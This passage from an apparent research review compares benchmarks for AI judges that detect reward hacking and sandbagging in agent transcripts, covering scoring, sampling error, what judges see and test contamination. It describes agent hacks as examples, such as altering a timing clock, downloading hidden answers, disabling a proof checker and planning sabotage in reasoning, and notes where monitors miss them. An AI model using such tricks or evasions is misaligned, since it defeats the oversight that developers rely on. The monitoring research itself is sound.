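Even when a judge correctly flags a transcript of a million characters, a reviewer still has a lot to read. HackBench therefore asks judges to identify the commands that carried out the hack. Li and colleagues number every command and compare the numbers the judge returns with those in the labels. Precision is the share of commands named by the judge that are hacks, and recall is the share of hack commands that the judge names. They compute precision, recall and F1 for each transcript, then average each score over all 169 transcripts.

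| Judge | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 54.10 | 56.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.47 | 54.59 | 58.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.90 | 57.87 | 55.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 38.39 | 44.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

These results, from October 2026, are on a very different scale from GPT-5.2's on TRACE, though the numbers may look close. On average, 4.4% of the commands in a HackBench transcript are hacks, so a judge that named every command would have an F1 of at most about 8. Claude Opus 5's 64.88 is far above what a judge could get by guessing.

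Claude Opus 5's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall. This can't happen on a single transcript, but it happens here because each score is averaged across transcripts. If a judge has precision 1 and recall 0.1 on one transcript, and the reverse on another, its average precision and average recall are both 0.55, but its F1 is only 0.18 on each transcript. The gap therefore suggests that Claude Opus 5 named too few commands on some transcripts and too many on others.

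Averaging by transcript also prevents a few long hacks from dominating the score. One transcript contains 383 of the benchmark's 1,312 hacked commands, or 29%, but has the same weight as a transcript with one hacked command. When a transcript has only one, a judge that names it along with one innocent command gets an F1 of 0.67. Naming two innocent commands lowers this to 0.5. An average F1 of about 0.65 could come from a judge that names exactly the right command in two thirds of transcripts and scores zero on the rest, or from one that nearly always finds the right command but adds an innocent one. A reviewer would much prefer the second judge, since checking one extra command is quick.

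Judges can be good at detecting misbehaviour and still poor at locating it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) measures both abilities on decomposition attacks, which split a harmful job into steps that look harmless. The best judge had an area under the curve of 0.96 for telling harmful runs from benign ones. On a separate measure for finding the harmful part of the run, the best result was 0.50.

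Deshpande and colleagues check a judge's explanations differently. Their Match Rate is a macro F1 for whether the judge's descriptions of the hacks it correctly flags fit the labelled types. GPT-5.2 scored 61% on single transcripts. Because missed hacks are left out, a judge that flags only the most obvious cases could score well. The measure is also fairly lenient, because Claude Opus 4.5 decides whether a description fits after being given the correct types and told to be generous.

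### Sampling error

All these scores would come out differently if the benchmark's makers had happened to collect other examples of the same kind. For a rate p measured on n independent examples, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A catch rate of 87% on MALT's 103 natural examples of reward hacking has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the true rate for such hacks could plausibly be from 80% to 93%. A miss rate of 30% on AutoMonitor-Bench's 1,505 misbehaving samples has a margin of error of 2.3 points.

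Areas under the curve have no such simple formula, so researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw examples at random with replacement from the benchmark, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. METR drew separately from the misbehaving and the benign runs. For o4-mini as a judge of reward hacking, it reports a range of 0.79 to 0.89 for the area, so the judge could be mediocre or fairly good.

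The margin formula fails when a judge makes no errors, since it gives a margin of zero. As with METR's check of a hundred edited runs, a clean record still leaves room for some errors. For a judge with no false alarms in n benign transcripts, solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 5% gives

f ≈ 3 / n

as the highest false alarm rate that is still reasonably consistent with that record. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on all 249 of TRACE's benign transcripts, its true rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 false alarms in every 100,000 benign runs. Showing that a judge's rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign transcripts without a single false alarm.

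Deshpande and colleagues average their results over three runs. This reduces the effect of a judge's inconsistency between runs, but it can't make up for a small number of transcripts, because each run uses the same ones.

Breaking results down by type of misbehaviour leaves even fewer examples. Quan and colleagues had at most 43 examples of environment exploitation, such as tampering with a test's time limit. Qwen 3.5 Flash judged 72% of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 67%, a difference of two transcripts. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest judge overall, did best with 79%. The researchers call these estimates indicative, and the margin of error, about 13 points, is too wide to rank the judges.

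The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, which they often aren't. If one agent attempts the same task five times and uses the same trick each time, a judge will probably catch all five or miss all five. For groups of m examples with correlation ρ between the judge's results within a group, the effective number of examples is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, MALT's 103 examples would carry as much information as about 47 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 87% would grow to nearly 10 points. The group size and correlation are illustrative, but some dependence is likely because 44 of the 98 runs behind those examples came from o3. *hacktrace* accounts for this kind of dependence by resampling whole problems in its bootstrap instead of individual attempts.

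If two judges read the same transcripts, the comparison between them is more precise than their separate margins of error imply, because a transcript that is hard for one is often hard for the other. On HackBench, Claude Opus 5 leads Muse Wonder by 3.4 points. If F1 varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for scores that are often near 0 or 1, each judge's average has a margin of error of about 6 points. Those margins alone wouldn't show which judge is better. A bootstrap might, if it resamples transcripts and recomputes the difference between the two judges each time, as *hacktrace* does with problems.

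## What the judge is shown

A score on any of these benchmarks depends on the model, the material it read and the question it was asked. GPT-5.2 scored 45% on TRACE when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. Anyone who tests a judge has to decide how many transcripts to show at once, whether to include the agent's reasoning, how much explanation to ask for, and whether the judge can inspect anything besides the transcript. A developer whose choices differ from the benchmark's can't assume the published score applies.

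### One transcript or several

Deshpande and colleagues gave judges groups of 1, 5 or 10 transcripts and asked for a verdict on each transcript. They took the idea of grouping from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares the rewards from a model's several attempts at the same task. They also set the share of benign transcripts in the groups to 25%, 50% or 90%. Each judge saw three different arrangements, so that one unusual grouping would not decide the result. They limited groups to ten transcripts because several judges could read only 200,000 tokens at once. A median HackBench transcript, at more than a million characters, would probably exceed that limit by itself.

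All the judges did better when shown groups of transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, which was extremely cautious on single transcripts, improved the most, by 34 percentage points in groups of ten. The published curves for group size show the Match Rate (how well a judge's descriptions fit the labelled types of hack) rather than detection. All the judges had Match Rates between 0.35 and 0.41 on single transcripts. These rose by about 35% in groups of five, and the gains levelled off between five and ten. The curves are hard to reconcile with the Match Rate of 0.61 that the same paper reports for GPT-5.2 on single transcripts, so the shape of the trend is probably more reliable than the exact values.

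Match Rates also rose with the share of benign transcripts, although GPT-5.2's changed less than the others'. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that benign transcripts help a judge separate hacking from ordinary work. The prompt's request for outliers may also contribute, because when three quarters of the transcripts in a group contain hacks, the honest ones are the outliers.

Grouping may also help because the judge can work out roughly how many transcripts to flag, which has little to do with understanding them. If nine in ten transcripts are benign, a group of ten has one hack. A judge that always flags exactly one transcript, and picks the right one a third of the time, has an F1 of 0.33 on the hacked transcripts and 0.93 on the benign ones. Its macro F1 is 0.63, the same as GPT-5.2's best result, though GPT-5.2 may have reached that score quite differently. In ordinary use, many groups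 would have no hack, and a judge that always flags one transcript would raise a false alarm on each of them.

Grouping is realistic during training, where the developer already has many attempts at the same task. It is also possible in evaluations that repeat each task. It is much less practical when someone uses a coding agent once to fix a bug in their own software, since there may be no comparable attempt to group with that one.

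TRACE's groups only loosely resemble those in training. TRACE called for a distinctive scenario in every transcript, so a group could easily contain one transcript about a payment system and another about sensor calibration. In a group of several attempts at one task, a judge could notice that one solution runs a hundred times faster than the rest, or reads a file that no other attempt needed. Real groups could therefore help a judge more than TRACE's do.

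They could also help less, because training spreads successful hacks. Suppose a share h of attempts use the same trick, independently of one another. The chance that a group of ten has no honest attempt for comparison is

h¹⁰

which is about 0.1% when half of the attempts cheat and 35% when nine in ten do. The judge would lose its points of comparison just when the problem had become most serious. TRACE's lowest benign share, 25%, doesn't reach that stage. A developer could keep some trusted solutions from before training and add one to each group, though nobody has tested this on TRACE.

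### With or without the agent's reasoning

METR tested judges on MALT with the agents' reasoning traces visible and with them hidden. Hiding the traces made little difference to how well the judges detected reward hacking, but it made them worse at detecting sandbagging.

METR attributes the contrast to where the evidence appears. An agent that hacks its reward has to act, for example by replacing the clock or linking to an existing model instead of training a new one, and this leaves code in the transcript. An agent that sandbags may only have to give a wrong answer or stop early, which honest agents also do. Some of MALT's sandbagging labels concern the reasoning itself, as with the agent that thought its task was part of training and did the work properly, and a judge can't detect these cases when the reasoning is hidden.

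The reward-hacking half of this comparison is based on few examples, because only 45 of the reward-hacking runs in MALT have reasoning traces. METR itself warns that this number is small. At a catch rate of 87%, the margin of error on 45 runs is about 10 points. Comparing the same runs with and without reasoning is more precise, but the test could still have missed a modest effect.

The sandbagging half has plenty of examples, but METR made them in a way that favours judges that can read the reasoning. It told the agents to sabotage their tasks without getting caught through their code or outputs, so the reasoning was the main place where evidence could appear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned its sabotage quite openly there. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might not write down such a plan, in which case the judge would gain much less from reading its reasoning.

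METR also tested whether judges need the reasoning to be easy to read. It had a model rewrite every trace in four ways: as a summary at most half as long, in vague and clipped phrases, in a mixture of languages, and with irrelevant digressions. One rewritten trace switches between English, Japanese and Russian mid-sentence, and in another, an agent looking for a password compares the file to its cat. The judges did about as well on these versions as on the originals.

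This is encouraging if future models drift into reasoning that people find hard to follow. But the rewriting changed the style and kept most of the content. The prompt for the vague version includes an example answer with the words "definitely should sabotage real thing", which a judge can recognise without following the rest. So the experiment does not test what happens when a model leaves its intention out of its reasoning.

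For that case, METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across tasks or evaluations. An agent that solves hard programming problems but fails much easier cybersecurity ones would look suspicious, even if each failure looked innocent on its own. This also uses several transcripts at once, but they come from one agent's work on different tasks instead of several attempts at one task.

The length of a transcript also forces a choice about what to show. METR divided its transcripts into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk, so that the judge always knew the task. A judge that reads one chunk at a time may see an agent create a file of answers without seeing the later command that submits them. Each additional chunk is also another opportunity for a false alarm. If a team flags a transcript whenever any of its k chunks is flagged, and each benign chunk has an independent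 false alarm rate f, the rate for the whole transcript is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a judge reads a harmless transcript in ten chunks and has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping the false-positive rate for the whole transcript at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per chunk.

### When the transcript contains an excuse

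Transcripts also contain opinions about the agent's work, from the user and from the agent itself. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen transcripts for each judge to compare the reasoning behind correct and mistaken verdicts. When judges were right, they tended to quote particular code and work out its consequences, such as that a test would always pass because it compared a value with itself. They also considered what an honest solution would have looked like, and examined the agent's justifications instead of accepting them.

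In two of the patterns behind missed hacks, judges relied on what the user or the agent said about the work. When the user in the transcript didn't notice a hack and approved the work, judges often called the hack benign because "the user explicitly accepted this". Judges also excused agents that were open about what they had done, such as one that admitted its code was inefficient. The judges seem to have treated the admission as a sign that nothing was wrong.

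This is a different mistake from the one o4-mini made with METR's altered clock, where it overlooked the trick instead of excusing it.

Approval and openness are sometimes good reasons for a benign verdict. If a user knows that a program is slow and is happy with it, few people would call the agent dishonest. But a developer training the agent would still want to know that it earned its reward with a poor solution. A judge can't tell which standard applies unless it is told whether the user's consent matters. Consent doesn't matter on TRACE, because the label depends on the hack and Claude deliberately wrote some of the users as too trusting.

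The 34 transcripts per judge show that these excuses accompany missed hacks, but not that the excuses cause the judge to miss them. Hacks that fool the user may also be harder for the judge to spot. Deleting the user's approval from a transcript and asking the judge for a new verdict would distinguish between the two explanations.

Judges also did much worse on hacks that depend on what the user intended. Deshpande and colleagues call a hack syntactic if it manipulates the mechanics of the evaluation, for instance by editing a test, and semantic if recognising it requires understanding the purpose of a requirement. Match Rates were between 0.6 and 0.95 for the more syntactic categories and between 0 and 0.4 for the more semantic ones, such as information leakage and tool abuse. The researchers suspect a limit in how language models generalise. But their semantic hacks include searching the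 web for a solution and adapting code from an example, which are acceptable in many jobs. To call them cheating, a judge needs to know the rules of the task, which not every transcript includes.

### Asking for a verdict or for evidence

Yang and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it has to support its verdict. Their direct prompt asks only whether the response contains misbehaviour. Their evidence prompt also asks the judge to name the kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the passages that reveal it. In a smaller follow-up, they added a few labelled examples before the direct question.

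The table gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate for the four judges whose results they report under all three prompts.

| Judge | Direct | With evidence | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

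With the evidence prompt, all four judges missed less misbehaviour, but three of them raised many more false alarms. This trade-off was clearest for explicit safety violations, where Gemini-2.5-Flash's miss rate fell from 6% to 1% while its false alarm rate rose from 40% to 66%. Yang and colleagues think that asking for evidence encourages judges to read too much into passages that are easy to quote. Across the judges, the evidence prompt helped less with sycophancy, perhaps because no single sentence shows a gradual drift towards the user's opinion. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose miss rate for sycophancy fell from 29% to 11%, though its false alarm rate more than doubled to 55%.

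They conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves a judge along the trade-off between the two errors. For the evidence prompt, the figures are slightly worse than that. AutoMonitor-Bench has equal numbers of misbehaving and benign samples, so a judge's accuracy is

1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2

By this measure, Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from about 75% to 68%, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each lost about four points. Qwen3-14B gained more than six points because it made fewer errors of both kinds. A developer therefore can't tell from one judge's results whether a prompt will help another.

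The experiment also can't show that the quotations caused these changes, because the two prompts differ in several other ways. Under the evidence prompt, the judge must look for any misbehaviour or "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or reliability, which is a broader task than under the direct prompt. The judge must also be conservative and report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. This instruction should have reduced false alarms, but they increased in most cases.

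The order of the answer also matters, because the required format puts the verdict before the quotations. A model that answers without reasoning beforehand outputs "true" or "false" before it selects any passage to quote, so the quotations can only justify a verdict already given. Asking for the relevant passages before the verdict would be a fairer test of whether evidence improves judgement.

Quotations may be useful even if they don't make the verdict more accurate. A program can check that a quoted passage appears in the transcript, and a reviewer can go straight to it. The reviewer can then dismiss each false alarm more quickly, but will have more of them to deal with.

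### The transcript or the environment

*BenchShield* tested a model that had the task description, the agent's transcript and the final result, but no records from the computer that hosted the run. The model therefore couldn't check, for example, which files the scorer had used or where the reward had come from. It judged each transcript three times, with an average accuracy of 36.4%. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of those without.

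The sample is 40 "reward-hacking and non-reward-hacking" transcripts from 26 tasks. The error rates don't match a total of 40 transcripts, but they do match 40 of each kind, with 26 misses and 25 false alarms. Either way, the sample is small.

An accuracy of 36% is well below that of a coin toss, which suggests that many of the hacked runs looked innocent and many of the honest ones looked suspicious. That could easily happen if the researchers had chosen difficult cases. Their main experiment used 60 tasks where analysing the task's files could not determine whether an agent had exploited a weakness, so a verdict required evidence from the run. They present the transcript-only test as a comparison for that experiment, but it is unclear from their description of the sample whether its 26 tasks are among the 60. The 36.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how well judges do on transcripts in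 general. On MALT, judges that read only transcripts ranked reward hacking far better than chance.

*BenchShield* contrasts the 36% with 96% for its full system, which combines host records with model auditors. The two figures come from different sets of runs. The full system could also decline to answer, which it did on 18 of 144 runs. Counting those as errors would lower its accuracy to 84%. That is still a large advantage, but the comparison can't show how much of it comes from the host records.

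One of the paper's examples shows what those records can add. An agent working on a mathematical proof edited a stored build of the project, which looks like tampering, but the edit had no effect because the scorer rebuilt the project from scratch. The agent succeeded instead by submitting source code that switched off part of the proof checker. A judge with only the transcript could see both attempts, but might not know which one had earned the reward.

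In another example, the host records did not reveal the tampering. An agent had to write a program that would make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program first rewrote the robot's description so that the parts weighed almost nothing, which meant nearly any movement would satisfy the physics checks. The host recorded only the agent writing the file it was supposed to submit, because the tampering happened later, when the scorer ran the program. A model auditor caught it by reading the program and its revisions in the transcript.

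*BenchShield* gave that auditor only the submitted file, its history and the purpose of the task, not the whole transcript. It divides the work between six auditors and gives each one only the evidence relevant to its question. Selecting the right evidence may matter as much as adding more. The full process costs between $5 and $10 per run, which is affordable for checking important results but expensive for reading every attempt in training.

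#### Judges that can look for themselves

A judge can also collect its own evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read transcripts with judges that could use tools. It has 516 transcripts from 155 tasks, which involve web research, files and databases, and office software. For web research, the judges with tools could search for information and read pages. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state of its computer, and these judges could then open files, query the database or examine the screen.

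Tools raised the F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The scores without tools were poor if half of the transcripts are successes, since a judge that approves everything would then have an F1 of about 67. The gains were largest on presentation slides (31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek-V3.2) and smallest on databases (2 and 6 points). It is hard to tell from a list of clicks how a slide ended up, whereas database commands and their outputs are already text.

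Better models can partly make up for the missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5 mini with them. Allowing more rounds of interaction also helped, especially when the limit had been low. More reasoning did not always help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting and 73.8 at its highest. More kinds of input did not always help either. On word-processing tasks, judges did best with screenshots alone and did worse when a text description of the screen's contents was added.

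Shi and colleagues label transcripts by whether the agent completed the task, not by whether it misbehaved. Access to the final state is well suited to checking completion, because it can expose an agent that claims to have updated a database but hasn't. It is less useful when an agent gets the right result by forbidden means. In one of *BenchShield*'s cases, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The submitted file was correct, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong, but the transcript showed the download.

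A judge that investigates a cheating agent's computer can also be misled by tools the agent has altered. If it reran METR's timing script with the altered clock still in place, it would get the same false speed as the original scorer. To measure the true speed, it would need to run the agent's solution in a clean copy of the environment, with a clock that the agent's code couldn't change.

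## Contamination of the test set

A test set is contaminated for a judge when the judge, or the people who tune it, have information about the test set that they would not have about new cases. A developer may have trained the judge on the published transcripts or on the older material behind them. The judge may have helped to build the test, or the person who wrote its prompt may have chosen the wording by looking at the test results. Unlike giveaways, which are in the transcripts themselves, contamination depends on the judge's history, so the same benchmark can be clean for one judge and contaminated for another.

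### Published transcripts in training data

Anyone can download TRACE and HackBench, and the HackBench release includes the numbers of the hacked commands. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a later model may have read a transcript along with its label. If a judge remembers the labels of a share m of the examples and gets a share a of the others right, its measured accuracy is

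m + (1 − m)a

A judge that labels 70% of new transcripts correctly would score 82% on a test set if it had memorised 40% of the labels. It would then score higher than an uncontaminated judge that labels 80% correctly.

Contamination has already been documented in coding tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, as increasingly contaminated. The bugs come from open-source projects that many AI developers use as training material. When OpenAI tested leading models, all of them could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that affected their scores.

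The audit also covered the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Such flaws can help expose contamination, because a model that passes one of these tests may have seen the original fix in training. Wrong labels could do the same in a benchmark for judges. If a judge catches nearly all other misbehaviour but misses it in runs wrongly labelled benign, it may have learned the labels.

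None of the four teams reports a comparable check in the main account of its benchmark, so they provide no direct evidence that any judge has memorised their transcripts. Contamination by this route probably didn't affect their own results, since they tested models that already existed when they published. The risk is greater for later results. Quan and colleagues tested inexpensive judges on TRACE about nine months after its release, and some did better than the original results suggested. Contamination is a possible reason, but only for models whose developers collected training data after the release.

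Someone could run OpenAI's kind of check on a judge by showing it the first half of a transcript and asking for the rest. TRACE suits this well because Claude invented the file names, error messages and sensor readings, which a model would be unlikely to guess if it hadn't seen them. A judge that couldn't continue the transcript might still be contaminated, because it could remember that a scenario was a hack without being able to recite the transcript.

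The published papers can also leak information. Deshpande and colleagues withheld the list of 54 hacks from judges to avoid biasing the verdicts, but their paper prints the whole list with definitions. A model trained on the paper could learn that TRACE counts comment flooding, which a judge might otherwise dismiss as poor style, as a reward hack.

#### Holding back, marking and replacing transcripts

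METR released 7,179 of MALT's 10,919 runs and held back the other 3,740. It released only runs on tasks that were already public, partly to avoid contaminating its tests of agents, since a transcript can reveal the solution to a private task. METR can also use the held-back runs to test judges that may have trained on the public ones.

The two parts aren't random samples of the same runs. The public part covers 169 tasks with an average of about 42 runs each, and the held-back part covers 234 tasks with about 16 each. A judge might therefore do worse on the held-back runs simply because the tasks are harder. To allow for this, METR could compare a new judge with one whose developer finished training it before the release:

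excess = (new judge's public score − its held-back score) − (old judge's public score − its held-back score)

Suppose the old judge catches 85% of misbehaviour in the public part and 80% in the held-back part, while the new judge catches 95% and 84%. The new judge's gap is 11 points and the old judge's is 5. The 6-point difference would suggest that the new judge has an advantage on the published runs. But MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. If about a third of them are in the held-back part, as a third of all runs are, a catch rate near 87% in that part would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The comparison could therefore detect gross memorisation of the reward hacks, but not a modest advantage.

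Whether a held-back set stays secret also depends on who can use it. METR invites researchers who would benefit from the full dataset to ask for it, and each copy is another chance for a leak. Testing a commercial judge usually means sending the transcripts to its developer's servers, where their secrecy depends on the developer's terms. Yang and colleagues plan to review requests for the full AutoMonitor-Bench dataset because, they say, someone could use it to train harmful models. The restriction should also keep the samples out of routine web scrapes.

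An easier measure is a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters that the makers put in every published file. Developers can search for it and remove those files from their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. The string protects only against accidental training by cooperative developers, and it fails if someone copies the transcripts without it, which could easily happen when researchers convert several datasets to one format. The makers should keep the string out of the text they show to judges, because a judge that recognised it could identify the transcript as part of a test.

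Makers can also replace old transcripts with new ones. This looks affordable for TRACE, because the researchers published their generation prompts. If each reviewer took ten minutes per transcript, three reviewers would need a total of 320 hours to check 640 candidates, which would cost $6,400 at the $20 an hour that TRACE's reviewers earned. Refreshing HackBench would require new research runs and much longer transcripts.

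Scores on old and new versions may not be comparable, since hacks written by a different model could be easier or harder. A new test can also quickly become less useful. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch from SWE-bench Verified to the newer SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the share of its 731 public tasks that leading models passed rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too. The rise could reflect real progress, but it left much less room to distinguish the best models.

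### Familiar material in new examples

A judge's training data can overlap with a benchmark even if the judge was never trained on the benchmark itself. Yang and colleagues built a training set of 153,581 samples alongside AutoMonitor-Bench and made sure that no solution or reasoning trace appeared in both. This prevents a judge from memorising the benchmark's answers from the training set, but the rule as stated doesn't cover questions, so the same question could appear in both sets with different answers.

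Many of the questions were also public long before the benchmark was built. The harmful requests come from the test portion of HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of human preferences. The sycophancy samples draw on GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate science questions. A judge that has memorised the answer to a GPQA question can mark down a sycophantic response without solving the problem. A judge reviewing a company's own records would rarely have memorised the answers.

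The judges often missed sycophancy, even though every misbehaving answer in that category is wrong. A judge that relied heavily on such memories should find these answers easy to detect. Among four judges given the direct prompt, the miss rate ranged from 24% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 49% for Qwen3-14B. Some of the judges may never have learned the correct answers, or they may have known an answer was wrong without treating this as misbehaviour.

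Training on the same kind of material as the test set has a much clearer effect. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the small Qwen model in Yang and colleagues' experiment caught every new sample of insecure code but missed most specification gaming in code. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, and its miss rate on insecure code fell from 14.8% to 0.3%. Neither result required memorising test solutions, so keeping individual test examples out of the training data is a weak safeguard if both sets come from the same source.

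HackBench has a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues took 12 of its 13 research tasks from two existing collections, ResearchGym and AutoLab, and based the last on a published project. A judge whose training data included descriptions of those tasks may have learned what an honest solution looks like and what score it normally gets. This would help it detect suspicious results on HackBench, but not in a company's unpublished research.

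A stricter separation leaves out whole sources, as Quan and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiment. This works fully only if the datasets have separate origins, because two datasets can reuse the same coding problems under different names. Benchmark makers can also alter familiar questions, such as by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. They would then need to run the agents again, because the old responses would not match the new questions.

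### Models that help to build the test

All four benchmarks used language models in their construction, and several of those models also took the test.

| Benchmark | Model | Part in building or scoring the test | Result as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Wrote the transcripts; decided whether judges' descriptions matched the labelled hacks | No false alarms, but very low recall on single transcripts |
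| HackBench | GLM-5.2 | Produced some of the original runs; injected the hacks and updated later outputs | F1 of 32.33, last of eight |
| HackBench | GPT-5.5 | Produced some of the original runs; audited the injected hacks | F1 of 50.90, sixth |
| HackBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | Audited the injected hacks | F1 of 52.47, fifth |
| HackBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | Screened runs for natural hacks | F1 of 52.99, third |
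| AutoMonitor-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | Wrote some of the sycophancy responses | Missed 29% of sycophancy and flagged 25% of the benign responses in that category |
| AutoMonitor-Bench | Llama 3.1 | Wrote some of the specification gaming responses | Very many false alarms across the benchmark |
| MALT | Claude models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the elicited runs; Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning | METR's Claude judges did rather poorly |

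A judge might do better on transcripts it wrote, because the hacks match what it would classify as cheating. It might also do worse, because it may rate its own writing as natural and miss the hacks. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than equally good outputs from other models. Preference leakage is a related bias in which a judge favours material from a model it is connected to, for instance because both belong to the same family or one was trained on the other's outputs.

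A judge that favours familiar writing would miss more misbehaviour and raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 showed this pattern on TRACE, so if it was biased towards its own writing, the bias probably lowered its score. It may also just be cautious about flagging transcripts. It did much better when it judged transcripts in groups, so it could clearly recognise more of these hacks than it flagged one at a time.

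TRACE can't separate caution from self-preference because it has only one writer. A test with two models, A and B, could do so if each wrote some hacks and judged both sets. Let S(j, w) be the catch rate of judge j on hacks by writer w. The effect of judging one's own writing is then

[S(A, A) − S(B, A)] − [S(A, B) − S(B, B)]

If A is more cautious than B, the difference should appear in both brackets and cancel out. Suppose A catches 10% of its own hacks and 30% of B's, while B catches 45% of each. The result is (10 − 45) − (30 − 45) = −20 points, which would mean judges do worse on their own writing. The experiment would also need benign transcripts from both models, to check that a higher catch rate didn't come from flagging everything.

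GLM-5.2 came last on HackBench, and the simplest explanation is that it was the weakest judge of the eight. It had the lowest recall, which leniency towards its own hacks could explain. But it also had the lowest precision because so many of the commands it named were innocent, and leniency wouldn't explain that.

#### Finding and approving the examples

GPT-5.6 Sol's role gives it a more predictable advantage. Any natural hack it overlooked while screening was unlikely to enter the benchmark. This is the extreme case of the selection effect in natural examples, because the search and the judge are the same model. If the model has the same chance d of noticing a hack each time, its measured detection rate is

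E[d²] / E[d] = E[d] + Var(d) / E[d]

Suppose 60% of hacks are obvious, and the model detects 95% of those and 20% of the rest. It then detects 65% of all hacks, but 86% of the hacks that its own search added to the benchmark. The gap could be smaller in HackBench, because the model searched chunks of transcripts but judged whole ones, and it may make different errors in the two tasks.

Only 41 of the 169 transcripts contain natural hacks, but a modest advantage on them could change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol is third, about two points ahead of GPT-5.5 in sixth place. If its screening role raised its average F1 on the natural transcripts by nine points, removing that advantage would lower its overall score by 2.2 points and put it behind GPT-5.5.

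Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 audited HackBench's labels and later took the test themselves. They had often approved the labels they were scored against, which may have helped them on borderline cases. The four models that helped to build HackBench have an average F1 of 47.2, compared with 54.5 for the other four. This shows no sign of a large advantage, though differences in ability could be hiding one.

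Excluding the builders from the results would remove the most direct overlap, but HackBench would lose half of its judges. Claude Opus 5 would still lead, but it is closely related to Claude Opus 4.8. If the makers also excluded models closely related to the builders, only Muse Wonder, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.3 would remain, and two of those come from Meta, where Li and colleagues work. It may be more useful to keep every judge in the results, divide the building work among several models, and report scores separately for the part each one built. Makers could also choose builders that nobody plans to use as judges.

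#### AutoBenchmark and its leaked answers

AutoBenchmark, another part of Li and colleagues' *Aligning Autoresearch*, tests whether an AI agent can build a benchmark for research agents. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the tasks, attempted them alongside a smaller model, graded the answers and reviewed the quality of the benchmark. It then revised the tasks over ten rounds, trying to make them harder while keeping them valid.

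In one draft benchmark, the solver had to work out from neutral tables and figures whether authors had dealt with criticisms of their papers, but a note in one of the files gave away the answer by stating which requested comparisons were missing. Two tasks in another draft used well-known programming bugs, including a failure to reset a model's gradients between training steps. The reviewer thought the solvers had probably memorised these bugs from public discussions. Muse Spark scored 100% on the two tasks, but that doesn't prove it had memorised the bugs.

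Scores alone can't reveal such leaks, because a leaked answer and an easy task both produce high scores. In the run without human guidance, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three drafts. The reviewer rejected the first on all five of its criteria and the third on two, and accepted the fourth. It helped that the reviewer read the files as well as the scores, but the same model had written those files, so the reviewer could have missed the same problems as the writer.

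To check whether the agent had made the benchmark hard in general or only for the solvers it was trying to defeat, Li and colleagues ran models that had no part in the process. For a benchmark about replies to peer review, they compared a version built from one sentence of human direction with one built from detailed direction and selected sources. Each score below is an average over ten tasks.

| Solver | Took part in the process? | Brief direction | Detailed direction | Drop |
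|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | 84.4 | 43.5 | 40.9 |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | 83.7 | 51.2 | 32.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | No | 81.0 | 39.1 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 83.1 | 65.9 | 17.2 |

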